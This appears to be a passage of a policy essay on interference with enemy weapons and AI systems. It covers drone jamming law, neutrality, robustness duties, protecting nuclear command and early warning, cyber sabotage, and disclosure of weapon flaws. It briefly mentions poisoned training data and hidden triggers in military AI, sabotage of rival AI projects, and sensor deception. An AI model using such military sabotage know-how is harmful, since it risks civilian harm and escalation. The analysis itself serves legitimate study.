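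Alpha must still satisfy proportionality, which is difficult to calculate because it can seldom predict where a jammed drone will fall. It also may not know whether the drones carry a second navigation system that would make the jamming useless. Nijs argues that uncertainty about the second system reduces the advantage Alpha can claim and therefore the civilian harm it may accept. But that uncertainty should also reduce the expected harm, because a drone unaffected by the jamming won't stray into the flats.

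Alpha also has to consider other defences. If its headquarters is in a crowded district, it may have to use guns or directed-energy weapons such as lasers, provided they are available and would put fewer civilians at risk. Shooting down a drone over a city won't always be safer, because the drone still falls on the city.

#### Does it matter whose civilians they are?

Under the CCDCOE toolkit, the answer depends on where the weapon lands. A state that redirects a missile into the enemy's territory has launched a new attack, but a state that diverts it onto its own territory has not, because the act isn't "against the adversary". The toolkit applies this reasoning even to an officer who steers an incoming missile towards a civilian neighbourhood on his own side so that his government can accuse the enemy of a war crime.

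On this approach, Alpha's jamming of Beta's drones wasn't an attack, because the flats are in Alpha. The toolkit's test concerns the neighbourhood, which belongs to Alpha, while Nijs considers whether Alpha attacked Beta's drones. His approach seems better for jamming, because Alpha aimed at the drones, and harm to bystanders counts in the assessment of an attack wherever they live.

Even if the toolkit is right, people in the flats keep some protection. Van Benthem's *The redirection of attacks by defending forces* (2021) considers both human rights law and the law of war in cases where a state diverts a missile towards people under its own control. She cites a 2006 case in which Germany's constitutional court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down hijacked airliners with innocent passengers on board. Herbert Morrison had a similar concern in 1944 when he objected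 to redirecting the flying bombs from one part of London to another.

#### Deaths that neither side counts

These views also differ on what Beta must consider. Nijs argues that if Beta knows about Alpha's jammers, it must expect fewer hits and so a smaller military advantage, but it need not weigh the deaths that jammed drones may cause, because those count as part of Alpha's attack. If the jamming is only a parry, Beta remains the sole attacker and must allow for interference it can foresee.

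Either approach requires someone to consider the flats, but if each government picks the approach that suits it, neither may have to. Suppose the planners expect two civilians to die beside the headquarters and six more to die where jammed drones come down. If Beta adopts Nijs's view and counts two deaths, while Alpha adopts Boothby's and counts none, neither includes the other six in its assessment of proportionality. Kwik warns of this danger, writing that legal uncertainty could let both sides deny having been the attacker.

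Kwik now has funding for a research project on how the law regulates defences against enemy military AI. Boothby, who welcomed the project in August 2026, hopes it will clarify the cases between simple deflection and full control. He also asks who would be the perpetrator of a crime if one side's AI chose a target and interference by the other side's AI caused an attack on civilians. Kwik is also helping to draft a manual on AI in warfare, which could influence governments but couldn't bind them. The project runs from 2025 to 2027, according to the Asser Institute's *Dr Jonathan Kwik*, and experts were still holding workshops for it in spring 2026, according to the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Manual on International Law Applicable to Artificial Intelligence in Warfare*.

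### When the drone lands in a third country

If the drone instead misses the flats and crashes in Gamma, a country outside the war, other rules apply, some of them regardless of what Alpha intended. Tsvetelina van Benthem and Michael Schmitt consider both deliberate and accidental diversion in their Just Security article on the stray drones in the Baltic states. The table applies their conclusions to Alpha.

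| Legal question | Does Alpha's intent or foresight matter? | Answer if Alpha diverted the drone by accident |
|---|---|---|
| Did Alpha violate Gamma's sovereignty? | No | Yes |
| Did Alpha use force against Gamma? | Yes | Probably not, unless it disregarded a known risk |
| Did Alpha violate Gamma's neutrality? | Yes, but foresight can be enough | Not if the diversion was unforeseeable; otherwise it depends on the interests at stake |
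| Are Alpha and Gamma now in an armed conflict? | Yes | Probably not |

A state violates another's sovereignty if its interference contributes materially to an armed drone entering the other's airspace without permission, even if somebody else built and launched the drone. Van Benthem and Schmitt consider Russia's violation beyond dispute, but that depends on Russian interference having sent the drones across the border. The Finnish investigation supports this better than the evidence on some of the Baltic crashes does. Van Benthem and Schmitt's reasoning would also seem to apply to Beta, since its launch contributed to the incursion.

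Intent matters more for the use of force. The United Nations Charter forbids force "against" another state, and van Benthem and Schmitt take that word to imply a purpose. Governments have generally not treated stray munitions or navigation errors as force against the country affected. A state can still be using force if it knows that its jamming is likely to push armed drones over a border and takes no precautions. Van Benthem and Schmitt think the damage in Latvia and Estonia was serious enough to count as force if the mental element was present. They lean towards the same view of an armed drone that enters another state and harms nobody.

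Even then, they don't think the incidents amounted to an "armed attack", which would let the victim use force in self-defence. The International Court of Justice reserves that term for the gravest uses of force, but the United States applies it to every unlawful use of force. On the American view, an unlawful use of force that only broke a chimney could permit a forcible response.

Neutrality law protects countries that stay out of a war, but it also recognises that the warring states must be able to fight. If a spillover was foreseeable, van Benthem and Schmitt weigh these two interests against each other. Protecting an oil port counts in Russia's favour, but the crashes in March had shown what its interference might do before the strike on the Latvian depot in May. They call this a close case but conclude that Russia violated neutrality even if it didn't mean to divert the drones. Evidence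 that Russia had another way to protect the ports would help settle the question.

The usual excuses don't help Russia much. It can't plead an irresistible outside event, because its own interference contributed to the incursions. It also can't claim self-defence, because Ukraine is the state defending itself. If Alpha were a victim of aggression, this objection to self-defence would not apply. A plea of necessity would still fail if the stray weapons seriously impaired one of Gamma's essential interests.

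Gamma's legal position is therefore stronger in one respect than that of the people in the flats, because it has a claim against Alpha for the incursion even if nobody could have foreseen it. Gamma can demand reparation and shoot down drones that enter its airspace. It can also take non-forcible steps that would otherwise be unlawful to make Alpha stop and pay for the damage. Alpha may still not comply, but this gives a defender who cares little about people across the border a reason to consider them.

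### The duty to make weapons resist interference

A state may have to prepare its weapons for jamming long before an attack. Boothby, whom Kwik quotes, argues that the duty of constant care requires a state to do everything feasible to ensure that its weapons "remain robust against the kinds of known cyber interference" that would make them indiscriminate. He derives the same obligation from the ban on indiscriminate attacks, which covers weapons that an attacker can't direct at a specific military target.

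Nijs applies the idea to satellite jamming. Where feasible, Beta should give its drones a second means of navigation, check their resistance to interference in the legal review that the Protocol requires for new weapons, and monitor how they perform in use. If Beta knows about Alpha's jammers and takes no feasible steps against them, it might itself be launching indiscriminate attacks.

No treaty states this duty explicitly, and it has limits. Kwik would hold an owner responsible only for interference that the owner could foresee and identify. An owner that trains its software on data from an unsafe source is easier to blame than one that protects its data properly and is still caught by a sophisticated hidden trigger. What is feasible also depends on the circumstances. An army that launches thousands of cheap drones may argue that it can't afford a second navigation system on each. That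 argument gets weaker if the same drones keep going astray, because the risk is well known by then and the army has had time to respond.

Nijs describes robustness as an area where military effectiveness and humanitarian considerations "clearly converge". They converge for Beta, because robust drones would hit the headquarters and spare the flats, but Alpha wants the drones to miss both. The law lets Alpha try to make the drones fail, within the limits on harm to civilians, but it also seems to require Beta to make that harder. If Beta neglects this duty, Alpha could accuse it of using drones that are too easy to jam, even though Alpha's air-defence officers would prefer to face such drones.

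The conflict is only partial, because the duty as Boothby describes it concerns interference that makes a weapon indiscriminate. A drone that disarms its warhead when it loses its position would do much less harm if it hit the block of flats, and it would no longer threaten the headquarters. Disarming the warhead might satisfy the law just as well as adding a second navigation system, and it would suit Alpha far better. But the choice is Beta's, and Beta has strong military reasons to buy the navigation system.

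## Are there weapons a state wants its enemy to control even in war?

A state at war may lawfully try to make its enemy's weapons fail, but it sometimes has good reason not to. Most wars stop when governments order their own forces to stop, and a government that has lost contact with its forces can't do that. If both sides have nuclear weapons, each also depends on the other to recognise that no nuclear attack is under way. The neighbour on the disputed border could want a single drone to obey orders and still miss. It faces a harder choice about the systems that command the drones, because one radio network can carry both the order to attack and the order to stop.

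### Ending a war and keeping it limited

By August 1945 American forces had sunk most of Japan's fleet and burned many of its cities, but they needed its chain of command to survive. More than three million Japanese troops were still overseas, many of them undefeated. Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, argued for keeping the emperor because those armies would surrender only on his word. The night before Japanese radio broadcast the emperor's recorded surrender announcement, rebel officers occupied the palace and searched for the recording. They didn't find it, and most of the armies overseas obeyed.

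According to *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026), India and Pakistan have a telephone line between the heads of their military operations, set up after their 1971 war. In May 2025, after four days of strikes, the two officers used it to agree to stop firing. Within hours there were reports of drones over Indian Kashmir, and each government accused the other of breaking the truce, but it held.

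A call to arrange a ceasefire achieves little if the officer who answers can't reach his own crews. Suppose he has 300 armed drones in the air and jamming blocks one recall order in ten. Thirty drones will still attack after the ceasefire, and the side that jammed them may think the enemy broke its promise. It can avoid this by switching off its jammers when the ceasefire begins. But it can't quickly restore a command post it has bombed or software it has corrupted, so a state that expects to negotiate has reason to prefer interference it can stop.

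The Pentagon promised in 2022 to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decisions to "initiate and terminate" the use of nuclear weapons, as CNAS's *AI Nuclear Weapons Catastrophe Can Be Avoided* (2023) notes. An order to terminate may be harder to deliver than an order to initiate, because by then the enemy has had time to attack American communications.

Control also keeps a war from spreading. If the neighbour wants to fight over a valley without risking its capital, it needs the other government to be able to hold back its air force and long-range missiles. It also needs to be able to tell whether a missile was launched on purpose. In March 2022 India accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile, which flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistani airspace and crashed. India didn't use its hotlines and acknowledged the accident only two days later. Alberque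 and colleagues report that some Pakistani leaders still believe the launch was deliberate. If the two countries had been at war, hardly anyone in Pakistan would have believed it was an accident.

Russia took more care in November 2024, when it notified the United States before firing a new ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. It gave up a little surprise so that another nuclear power would not misread the attack. The United States was arming Ukraine but was not at war with Russia, so this isn't a case of one enemy reassuring another.

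### Early warning

Nuclear powers watch for attack with satellites that detect the heat of a missile launch and radars that track the missile later. If leaders believe an attack is coming, they may feel pressure to fire before it destroys their own missiles. A country with poor warning systems may therefore mistake something harmless for an attack and launch its missiles. An enemy may also be tempted to strike that country first, because it won't see the incoming missiles in time to respond.

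A Norwegian research rocket set off an alarm in Russia in 1995. Russian radars could show only that its altitude and speed resembled those of an American Trident missile, according to the Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies in Moscow. The rocket was flying away from Russia, but on a path that an attacker could have used to blind the radars before a larger strike. President Yeltsin helped assess the alarm, and Russia did not fire. Russia has never released the official details, so it is hard to say how close the decision was.

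The same alarm is more dangerous in war because leaders have more reason to expect an attack. Under Bayes' rule, the odds of an attack after an alarm equal the odds before it multiplied by how much more likely the alarm is on a day with an attack than on a day without one. Suppose a radar detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one quiet day in a thousand. An alarm is then 990 times more likely on a day with an attack. In peacetime, leaders might put the chance of a nuclear attack that day at one in 100,000, and an alarm would raise it to only about 1 per cent. During a conventional war, they might start at one in a hundred, and the alarm would raise it to about 91 per cent.

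If the country also has equally reliable satellites that err independently, and they detect nothing, the 91 per cent falls to about 9 per cent. An enemy that blinds the satellites during the war removes the evidence most likely to prevent a mistake. It also gives the country a new reason for alarm, because a nuclear first strike might well begin that way. The neighbour can therefore have a stronger interest in the other side's early warning working once war breaks out.

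#### What became of the agreements

The United States and the Soviet Union recognised this interest early. In 1971 they promised to notify each other immediately of any interference with their missile-warning systems. Since 1988 each has also had to give the other at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, including the launch area and where the warheads should land.

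After the Norwegian alarm, the United States and Russia tried to go further and share what their sensors detected. In September 1999 they agreed to set up a temporary centre in Colorado, where American officers would give Russian observers missile-warning data as computer dates changed to 2000 (Kozaryn, 1999, *US and Russia Will Share Early Warning Missile Launch Data*). A permanent Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow was to follow. The June 2000 agreement mentions the need to prevent "a missile launch caused by such false warning" (GovInfo, 2000, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*). Sixteen Americans and 19 Russians were to staff the Moscow centre around the clock. It would first cover American and Russian long-range missiles, and later shorter-range missiles and launches by third countries.

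The centre never opened. Talks stalled in 2001, according to Alberque and colleagues, when the new Bush administration gave priority to missile defence and the two sides argued over funding, taxes and liability. A companion agreement of December 2000 would have added notices before and after launches, including space launches. Russia refused to carry it out while the United States and NATO went on building missile defences in Europe. In 2008 President Bush told Vladimir Putin he worried that test launches could cause a misunderstanding that led to nuclear war, but apparently nothing came of it. Further talks under President Obama made little progress, and the two countries gave up after Russia violated the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles.

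The modest 1988 agreement has lasted much longer. Russia says it kept sending notices after 2023, when it stopped implementing New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear forces. New START expired in February 2026. Alberque and colleagues infer that both countries still comply with the 1988 agreement, because neither has accused the other of stopping. This evidence is reasonable but indirect, since compliance records are mostly confidential.

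The difference may be what each agreement requires a state to reveal. A launch notice discloses a test that the other side would probably detect anyway. Shared sensor data could show how well a country's satellites and radars work. The history also suggests a shared interest doesn't guarantee cooperation, because either side can withhold it to get something else. Russia hoped openness about missiles would weaken the American case for missile defence, and when it didn't, Russia withheld the notices.

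Helping a rival detect attacks also weakens the helper's ability to strike first, because a rival that detects an attack in time can launch its missiles before they are destroyed. This would not matter to a state that would never strike first, but American planners did not rule out striking first.

### Plans to disable an enemy's command

During the 1980s the Soviet Union feared a "decapitation" strike, a surprise attack that would kill its leaders or cut them off before they could respond. Fischer (1997) recounts in *A Cold War Conundrum* that Soviet intelligence services went on alert in 1981 to look for American preparations. The Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War* describes their warning programme, RYaN, as part of the Soviet response to the feared strike.

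The fear had some basis. An East German intelligence officer obtained documents, allegedly from a source in NATO, about a secret American programme called CANOPY WING. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, list some of its reported measures from a later article by Fischer:

- microscopic carbon fibres that would short-circuit communications and weapons systems;
- electronic blocking of communications just before an attack, so that the Soviet Union could not order a counterattack;
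- precision weapons to destroy hardened command bunkers;
- computer-simulated voices that would give false orders to Soviet aircraft and submarines.

Gartzke and Lindsay think the programme was meant to support a pre-emptive NATO strike. Blocking communications alone would have achieved little, because the Soviet Union would have restored them and prepared to launch. Gartzke and Lindsay call the details sketchy, and a list of measures in captured documents doesn't show that any would have worked.

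The case for planning to attack an enemy's nuclear command system assumes that a nuclear war has begun or can no longer be prevented. Each launch order that is blocked may then save a city. Attacking the command system might stop many missiles at once, including those on submarines the attacker can't find. It is also easier to defend morally than retaliating against the enemy's population. A president who had refused to prepare for such an attack would have few ways to protect people from the missiles.

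The plans were also at least partly realistic. Long and Green, in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, argue that the United States became much better at tracking submarines and mobile missiles than most analysts believed, during and after the Cold War. Besides attacking command, the United States would thus have had a serious ability to find the weapons themselves.

Cyber operations offer a newer way to do this. American planners call attacks on a missile before it flies "left of launch" because they appear to the left of the launch on a timeline. An intruder might corrupt the missile's guidance, block the launch order or feed false data to the commanders. Lindsay (2019) argues that states have reason to penetrate an enemy's nuclear command for intelligence in peacetime and to disable its weapons in wartime, though he stresses that covert control is hard to gain. The preparation can also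 be very expensive. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium-enrichment machines, took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and engineers patched the flaws it exploited within weeks of its discovery.

Attacking an enemy's command system can also loosen control over its weapons. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system intended to pass on launch orders even if a strike had killed the leadership. Much about it is still secret, but the response resembles giving up a drone's radio link because the enemy keeps jamming it. A government that expects to lose contact with its missiles may delegate the launch decision to junior officers or machines, and neither is likely to be easier to call off.

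### Secret sabotage and overconfidence

Even a perfectly executed cyber operation could make a war more likely, according to Gartzke and Lindsay. They start from a common theory of war, in which states fight partly because they disagree about who would win or how much damage the fighting would do. Nuclear weapons reduce this disagreement because a state can parade its missiles through the capital without making them much less dangerous, and both sides can see that a war would be ruinous. But cyber operations depend on flaws that the victim hasn't noticed, so the attacker must keep the operations secret.

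A crisis between nuclear powers resembles the game of chicken, in which each side hopes that the other will give way. To see how sabotage affects such a crisis, suppose that winning is worth 1 to a state, giving way to a firm opponent is worth −1, war is worth −*D*, and both sides giving way is worth 0. A state does better to stand firm only if it puts the chance that the other will give way above (*D* − 1)/*D*. If *D* is 100, it must be more than 99 per cent sure.

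Now suppose that one state secretly disables most of the other's missiles, so that the first state would lose only 5 in a war. It will stand firm if it is more than 80 per cent sure that the second will give way. The second state still thinks that the first would lose 100, so it takes the first state's firmness for a bluff and stands firm too. It would have backed down if it had known that most of its missiles were disabled.

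The saboteur can't easily correct a victim's mistaken belief that its weapons still work. If the saboteur explains which launch computers it has penetrated, the victim can repair them. If it only hints at a secret capability, the victim has no reason to believe it. An ally of the victim may also take risks because it trusts protection that no longer exists.

Discovering the sabotage changes the danger but may not remove it. A victim that can't repair the damage may accept a compromise, or it may fire whatever still works while it can. If it can make the repair, both sides again agree on how destructive a war would be, but the victim has learned that its opponent was preparing to disarm it. A false alarm in the victim's security system could have similar effects even without sabotage. Gartzke and Lindsay consider sabotage that succeeds undetected the most dangerous case, and expect it mainly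 between a strong cyber power and a much weaker nuclear state, such as the United States and North Korea.

Gartzke and Lindsay's argument is theoretical, and no known war has started this way. It also assumes that disclosing a weapon ruins it, which isn't always true. A victim that learns of malicious code in its hardware may be unable to remove it before the crisis ends. Gartzke and Lindsay also acknowledge that the United States found ways to let the Soviet Union know that it could sink Soviet missile submarines, without explaining how. Green and Long develop this objection in an article that Holmes (2020) reviews in *Article Review 145*. They dispute the conventional view of what a state gains and loses by revealing a secret capability. If a state can reveal enough to make its opponent cautious while keeping the essential details secret, the opponent need not be overconfident. Such partial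 disclosure seems easier with submarine tracking, which improves over decades, than with one software flaw.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang worry that a rival's progress towards superintelligent AI could prompt a preventive strike. They recently proposed a strategy of "mutually-assured AI malfunction". Under this strategy, described in Lonergan's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025), great powers deter one another from a bid for dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. This relies on rivals knowing about the threat, so Gartzke and Lindsay's objection applies to the cyber part of it. The objection applies much less to a threat to bomb a data centre, because a data centre is hard to hide and can't be patched against bombs.

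### Three ways in which interference with AI could spread a war

Hoffman and Kim's 2023 study for CSET, *Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage*, examines how AI failures might interact with a crisis and describes accidental, inadvertent and deliberate escalation.

A state can accidentally escalate a conflict if it uses AI in an attack, or interferes with an enemy's AI, and causes failures it didn't foresee. To protect its aircraft, for example, it might corrupt the software that sorts the enemy's radar tracks, without knowing that the same software supplies data to the enemy's missile-warning centre. The centre could then report an attack that nobody had launched.

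In inadvertent escalation, leaders act on bad information without realising how much they are escalating a confrontation. That information may come from an AI that is insecure, poorly trained or unsuited to the question. Software trained on peacetime exercises might mistake a rival's routine troop rotation for preparations to invade. The government using it would then move its own forces forward, and the rival would see a real mobilisation.

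Deliberate escalation begins when a state discovers that somebody has tampered with an AI system. Its leaders may doubt that their most important forces would work or survive, and if they already expect war, they may decide to strike before things get worse.

This last danger depends on discovery, while the one that worries Gartzke and Lindsay depends on secrecy, but the same operation can cause both at different times. Sabotage may make a state overconfident for two years and then desperate on the day a technician finds the intrusion. AI could make that day worse. Engineers can often patch an ordinary software flaw once they have found it, but they may struggle to establish what else a corrupted model has learned, and retraining it takes time that a crisis may not allow.

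CSET did not measure how likely any of these paths is, and its scenarios can't show whether frightened leaders would compromise or attack, so its recommendations are limited. It asks militaries to leave some judgments to people, especially about an enemy's intentions. It also asks the United States to commit to restraint in attacking AI systems where the risk of escalation is significant. Fooling the camera on one attack drone would seldom create that much risk.

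### Deception that protects retaliatory forces

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that deceiving an enemy's sensors does not always make a crisis worse. He doubts that AI will be able to find every mobile missile and submarine by combining data from satellites, drones and other sensors. Many analysts fear that it will, because a state that expected to lose all its nuclear forces in a first strike would be under pressure to use them early.

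*More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025) gives two reasons for the claim in its title. Some of the data will be wrong, perhaps because the enemy planted it, and the computer needs a theory of what to ignore, which the data alone can't provide. The necessary calculations also grow faster than the available computing power as new data comes in, so an answer may arrive after the launchers have moved, too late to be useful.

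The second reason is weaker than it may sound, because the mathematical result concerns the worst possible case. Lin points out that ordinary battlefields may be easier and that an approximate answer may be good enough. The better argument may be that the hunted side will respond. It knows its own launchers, can test disguises against simulated attacks, and needs only some of its weapons to survive. The attacker must find nearly all of them without having seen the disguises beforehand.

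Decoys show how large this advantage can be. Suppose a state has 20 mobile launchers and adds 180 decoys that look the same to the attacker's sensors. An attacker with 100 perfectly accurate warheads could have destroyed all 20 launchers before the decoys were added, but now it will destroy ten on average, and its chance of destroying all 20 is about one in three million. The owner can wait during an alarm because some of its missiles will almost certainly survive.

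Geist uses the term "fog-of-war machines" for systems that create such confusion. Karadeniz (2025), in *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, lists radar deception, signal spoofing and AI-generated deepfakes among their methods. This is compatible with Hoffman and Kim's warnings if one distinguishes sensors used to find missiles from sensors used to warn of an attack. Hiding a launcher from an enemy's reconnaissance satellite makes a first strike less attractive, but hiding an incoming missile from the enemy's warning radar makes one more attractive, and making a false missile appear on that radar could provoke a launch.

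Deception can still go wrong, because two hundred apparent launchers leaving their bases may look like preparation for war, and false signals could spread from a targeting computer into a warning system. Long and Green's history also suggests caution, because the United States had considerable success against forces that their owners were trying to hide. It doesn't refute Geist, since AI may help the hiding side more in future than it did in the past. But a government shouldn't assume its missiles are safe merely because perfect surveillance is impossible.

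A state that fears its enemy will launch in a panic may therefore benefit when the enemy's decoys fool its surveillance satellites, even though its own air force paid for them.

### Sorting systems by when the interest reverses

The table applies when the neighbour and the drone's owner both have nuclear weapons and are fighting a conventional war that neither wants to become nuclear.

| The owner's system | What the neighbour wants from it | When that changes |
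|---|---|---|
| A drone or missile attacking on orders | To fail harmlessly | When the fighting stops |
| Front-line radar and targeting software | To miss the neighbour's forces | When errors endanger civilians or could widen the war |
| Recall links and timers | To work | If the same link also guides the weapon to its target |
| Field headquarters | To lose contact with their units | When a ceasefire is near |
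| National command of conventional forces | To keep control | If the neighbour is fighting to overthrow the government |
| Missile-warning satellites and radars | To work | If the neighbour decides to strike first with nuclear weapons |
| Protection of nuclear forces from a first strike | To work | If the neighbour decides to strike first with nuclear weapons |
| Nuclear locks and safety devices | To work | Never |
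| Nuclear command | To work | If the neighbour believes that a nuclear attack is certain |

A state loses little if its enemy loses control of one munition after ordering an attack. Higher in the enemy's chain of command, one failure affects more weapons, including those the enemy is still holding back, so the state has more to lose from the confusion than it gains in the battle. Field headquarters are a mixed case, and jamming them is better than destroying them because the state can stop jamming if talks succeed.

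A leader who wrongly believes that an attack is certain would stop wanting the enemy's nuclear command to work. She would disable it and perhaps cause the launch she feared. Cyber operations can take months or years to prepare, so a state that wants this option must plant the sabotage while it still wants the enemy's command to work. If the enemy finds the sabotage in the meantime, assurances that it was meant only for emergencies will not be very convincing.

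The table also treats conventional and nuclear systems as separate, but they often aren't. The same satellite may warn of both a battlefield missile and a nuclear attack, and senior American officers have called for "seamless integration" of conventional and nuclear command, as Lin notes. An enemy that attacks such a network to win a conventional battle may also cut the owner's nuclear communications, deliberately or not. The owner could reduce this danger by keeping the networks apart, but that would make the nuclear one easier to identify, and the owner would have to trust the enemy to spare it.

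## Should a state tell a rival about a flaw it could exploit?

A state that discovers a flaw in its rival's weapons can tell the rival about it, so that the rival can fix it, or keep quiet and exploit the flaw if war comes. The choice is hardest when the flaw endangers civilians in peacetime but would help the state's forces in war.

### An airliner mistaken for a bomber

Suppose the owner of the border drone also has an air-defence system whose AI tracks aircraft on radar and labels each one an airliner, a friendly aircraft or an enemy bomber. When two aircraft pass close together, their echoes merge for a few seconds, and the software sometimes swaps their labels. The neighbour learns of this when the system's targeting radar locks on to an airliner that has just crossed the path of one of the neighbour's bombers. In war, those bombers could fly close to the owner's fighters, pick up the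 "friendly" label and reach their targets.

If the neighbour reports the flaw, airliners become safer and an accident is less likely to start a war. But the neighbour also loses a way through its rival's air defences and reveals how closely it watches them.

The answer depends on how likely and how deadly an accident or a war would be, and on whether an accident could start a war. Suppose the flaw has a one in 1,000 chance each year of bringing down an airliner with 200 people on board, so that silence leads to 0.2 expected deaths a year. Suppose also that the chance of war is 2 per cent a year, and that in a war the flaw would save 50 of the neighbour's aircrew, which works out at one expected life saved a year. On these figures silence looks better. But if one shootdown in 20 led to a war that killed 20,000 people, silence would lead to another expected death a year (0.001 × 0.05 × 20,000),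 and telling the owner would be slightly better.

If the chance of war rises to 5 per cent, being able to exploit the flaw saves an average of 2.5 lives a year, and silence is again the better choice. If more flights use the route and the chance of a shootdown rises to one in 100, silence leads to an average of 12 deaths a year, and telling the rival is clearly better. The calculation leaves out a great deal, including what else the neighbour might lose if it lost the war and how its allies would react if they learned that it had known about the flaw.

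The owner may also find the flaw without being told. This possibility matters more if war is distant than if it is equally likely every year, when an early discovery ends both the danger to airliners and the military advantage. Suppose the neighbour expects no war for five years, and the owner has a 30 per cent chance each year of removing the flaw. The flaw then has only a 17 per cent chance (0.7⁵) of lasting until war becomes possible, but it endangers passengers from the first day.

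A crisis makes war more likely, and usually a shootdown too. In January 2020, hours after Iran fired missiles at American forces in Iraq, an Iranian air-defence crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner leaving Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iranian investigators blamed a misaligned radar and a crew that fired without permission. The neighbour therefore can't assume that a growing chance of war strengthens the case for silence.

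The neighbour can also protect some passengers without telling the owner anything, by keeping its bombers away from civil routes and sending its own airlines another way. This uses up fuel and training time, and it doesn't protect an airliner that crosses the path of another state's bomber. But it is a sensible first step while the neighbour decides what else to do.

### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

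American agencies face a similar choice when they find a zero-day, a software flaw that the maker doesn't know about. They can use it to break into other people's computers or report it so that the maker can fix it. According to *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, the government exploited such flaws from at least the 1990s but had no process for weighing different agencies' interests, or "equities", until it created the Vulnerabilities Equities Process in 2010.

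Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* describes the procedure. The agency that finds a flaw recommends keeping it secret or disclosing it. A secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day, and they have five days to respond. If they disagree, a review board votes. Its members include the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA), Cyber Command and the departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Energy and State. If the board votes to disclose the flaw, the agency has seven business days to do so. If the board keeps the flaw secret, it reconsiders the decision every year, or within one business day of learning that criminals or foreign governments are using the flaw.

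Under the 2017 charter, the board considers how widely the software is used, how likely others are to find the flaw and how much damage they could do with it. It weighs this against the flaw's value for intelligence, policing and military operations, and takes into account relations with companies and other countries. The charter favours disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw. The White House said that publicising every flaw would reduce the government's ability to act against very capable opponents.

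The government has said it discloses more than 90 per cent of the flaws that go through the process. Lincoln Daily News reported a similar NSA figure, more than 91 per cent, and a former White House official's caution that the agency had probably used many of those flaws before reporting them. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports that agencies disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023, including ten they had decided to keep in earlier years, but it gives no percentage. The intelligence agencies don't record how many of the 39 were repaired.

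The published figures are weak evidence of how often the government chooses disclosure. The appendix gives no total for the year, so readers cannot check whether the 39 disclosed flaws were 90 per cent of cases, which would mean the board kept only about four secret. The process also exempts flaws that agencies buy under a non-disclosure agreement or receive from foreign governments on similar terms.

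As Zero Day points out, an administration can also change any part of the process except the duty to report to Congress, which is statutory. Jason Healey of Columbia University feared that the second Trump administration would make keeping flaws secret the default. In 2026 the White House created Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse through which companies can share flaws that AI models have found, as the law firm Wiley describes in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026). It may help companies make repairs, but it doesn't settle which flaws an intelligence agency should keep secret.

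Much of the procedure would suit the airliner case. The neighbour could set a deadline for the first decision, give somebody outside the air force a vote and review any decision to stay silent every year. The main difference is who benefits from the repair. American agencies disclose flaws largely because American hospitals, banks and ministries run the same software. The neighbour doesn't use the owner's air-defence system, so unless its own citizens fly on the route, nobody involved in the decision may have a strong reason to argue for disclosure.

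A software company that receives a report will normally repair the flaw for all its customers, including the government that reported it, whereas a rival would repair a weapon aimed at the state that reported the flaw. The reporting state would also have to judge how much risk the flaw poses in a secret system that it can only watch from outside. Katie Moussouris, a former security strategist at Microsoft, told Zero Day that even software makers struggle to judge this.

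### Faster disclosure in 2026

AI has made ordinary software flaws harder to keep secret. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a researcher who reported a flaw in an online shop and learned that ten people had already reported it within six weeks. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* reports that Project Zero, Google's team for finding software flaws, will cut the time it waits before publishing a flaw from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Anthropic is moving from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, because when one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too.

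Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026) describes a five-stage process that OpenAI has proposed for disclosing software flaws. The software's maintainers first confirm the flaw and test a repair, partly by having AI models attack it. They then give early notice to organisations that can protect others, bring in governments, inform a wider group and finally publish. Whether an organisation hears early depends on its protective role, how long it needs to act and whether it can handle sensitive information. Each recipient gets only the details it needs for its job.

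These rules are for ordinary software, but a similar process could handle flaws in AI models. A researcher who found a pattern that made a vision model overlook pedestrians could tell the developer first, then the carmakers that use the model, and publish after they had updated their cars. The deadline might have to be longer, because retraining a model usually takes longer than patching code.

The owner of the air-defence system would probably find its flaw sooner in this new environment if it uses AI to test its own software. But outsiders can't search secret military code as they search public code, so the neighbour may still keep its discovery from third countries for years. A warning also doesn't guarantee a quick repair. One week after researchers disclosed a severe flaw in PHP, a programming language used by most websites, the United States had repaired over a quarter of its exposed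 services and China only 4 per cent, according to Che in *Why the Cyberpocalypse Might Hit China Harder*. If the neighbour published its warning and the owner was slow to act, every other enemy of the owner would have time to use the flaw.

In Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026), Melissa Hathaway calls for disclosure to become a coordinated national and international effort. Governments can cooperate to fix flaws in PHP because nearly all of them depend on it, but they don't share an interest in repairing one country's air defences.

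### Proving that a weapon is safe

Without waiting for a warning, the owner could try to prove that its system spares airliners, which would reassure both the airlines and the neighbour. But the neighbour's air force might learn from the proof how to get past the system.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) presents a mathematical model of the same conflict in arms control. One state promises not to arm, and the other monitors it and offers concessions in return. Monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would do better to attack or arm itself than to keep the deal. Coe and Vaynman call these the transparency requirement and the security requirement.

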